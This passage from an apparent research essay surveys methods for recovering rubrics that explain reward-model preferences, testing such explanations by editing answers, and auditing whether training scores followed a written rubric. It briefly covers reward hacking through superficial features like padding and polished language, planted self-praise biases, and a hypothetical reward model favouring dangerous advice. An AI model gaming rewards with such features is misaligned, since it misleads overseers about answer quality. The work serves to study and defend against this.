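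The recovered text also doesn't capture all of the reward. Movva and colleagues' features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, which leaves a third unexplained. ARGO's best reported fit gets about 24% of pairs wrong. Some of this is noise, but some could reflect a rare and serious preference. If a reward model favoured dangerous advice in one pair out of 500, a rubric that got every such pair wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

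Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model name 15 dimensions on which chatbot answers differ, and these covered only about 6% of the variation between answers. That variation includes every kind of difference, most of which may not matter to anyone. So although the remainder looks much larger here, the dimensions don't necessarily miss 94% of people's preferences.

A rubric fitted to a reward model may also describe biases that the model inherited from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in their values, and that such differences persisted when the models were trained on the same kind and quantity of preference data. Part of ARGO's rubric for general users may therefore describe the language model that OpenAI started from. This makes the rubric weaker evidence about the users,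 but not about what training will reward, since the reward includes those biases.

### Testing an explanation by editing answers

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's preferences by editing answers and scoring them again. The same kind of test could have separated goblins from playfulness in OpenAI's audit. One model looks at two answers and suggests which feature made the reward model prefer one of them. Another model adds that feature to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one, while trying to change nothing else. The explanation passes if the losing answer's score rises and the winning answer's score falls.

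He and colleagues then trained the explaining model to favour suggestions that pass. Across three reward models, its explanations correctly predicted which answer the reward model preferred in 82% to 92% of cases, but only 38% to 48% passed the editing test in both directions. If an edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, about 25% would pass by chance. Some failures probably come from the editing, because it is hard to make an answer more confident without changing anything else. Even so, an explanation can predict a preference very well without identifying its cause, and agreement on held-out pairs, which ARGO maximises, tests only the prediction.

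### Would editing the rubric change the model?

A developer who dislikes the phrase "even if minor inaccuracies" in a rubric might delete it and train a policy on the edited version. Sodhi and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether such edits would remove the unwanted preference and lead to better policies. They propose testing this by training policies on edited rubrics, then checking the targeted behaviour and looking for new failures.

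The doubt is reasonable. The phrase may not be what makes the judge tolerate inaccuracies, especially if the rubric lets the judge decide how to weigh the criteria. Using the judge as the reward would also discard anything the reward model had learned that isn't in the rubric, including useful preferences.

Recovered rubrics can at least train useful models. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model derive criteria by contrasting preferred and rejected answers, and drops any rubric that fails to reproduce the original preference. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) alternately trains the rubric writer and the judge so that together they predict preferences better. Both papers report improved policies. The criteria in these systems are guesses about why people preferred certain answers, even though they look like a developer's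 instructions.

There is also some evidence that developers can use a recovered description to repair the reward model or its data. Movva and colleagues found the LMArena examples in which people had voted for harmful answers over refusals, and changed the labels. This improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without lowering overall performance. In another study, He and colleagues added superficial features, such as padding and polished language, to answers that people had rejected, and trained reward models to keep rejecting them. On a test of resistance to reward hacking, one model's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

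In two experiments with about 450 people each, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants what a model had inferred about their preferences from each choice and let them correct it. The corrections made the model better at predicting their later choices about moral dilemmas and films. But all of these results concern models that predict or score preferences, so they don't establish that a policy trained on the repaired reward would behave as intended.

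### Checking a written rubric against a recovered one

The same search could in principle check whether training followed a written rubric. An auditor would take the answers and their scores from a training log, fit a second rubric to them without looking at the original, and compare the two.

The choice of judge for the search is critical. Suppose GPT-4o-mini graded a medical run and sometimes accepted "sensible habits" as a warning about alcohol. If GPT-4o-mini also reads the candidate rubrics, the original text already reproduces the scores almost perfectly, mistakes included. The search could return the written rubric, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the scores had followed it. A stronger judge therefore has to read both texts. Let A(t) be the share of held-out pairs that this judge, reading text t, ranks as the assigned scores did. The auditor can then calculate

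gap = A(recovered) − A(written)

A clearly positive gap would mean the scores followed a pattern that the written rubric, read carefully, doesn't contain. In the example, a recovered rubric with the criterion "mentions healthy habits" would predict the scores better than the original. If the training judge had made only random mistakes, both values of A would fall and the gap would stay near zero.

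Comparing the wording of the recovered and written rubrics would require a further control, because different texts can fit the same rewards equally well. The auditor could have the stronger judge score the same answers with the written rubric, recover a text from those scores, and see how much its wording differs from the original. The text recovered from the training rewards would suggest that the training judge departed from the rubric only if it differed from the original by more than that. Even then, a criterion might be missing from the recovered text simply because every answer passed it.

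The method would suit a general standard, such as Kimi K2's core rubrics, better than a separate rubric for each prompt, because ARGO produces one rubric for a whole domain. Eight rollouts for one prompt give only 28 pairs to compare, which is very little evidence for recovering 26 criteria.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for a rubric used in training. The closest is a small test by Findeis and colleagues, who created paired choices from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often closely matched the rules. But each dataset had only three rules, with ten pairs per rule and no weights to recover, and the labels followed the rules by design.

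Movva and colleagues compared recovered features with the reasons people wrote for their own choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the written reason matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. Hitzig and colleagues had written criteria and rankings from the same people. They could have fitted a second set of criteria to the rankings, but they used the data only to test the written ones.

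The biases that Wang and colleagues planted in CHERRL would allow a stricter test, because researchers would know in advance what a search should find. In the runs with the self-praise bonus, a working search should recover a criterion rewarding self-praise from the scores alone.
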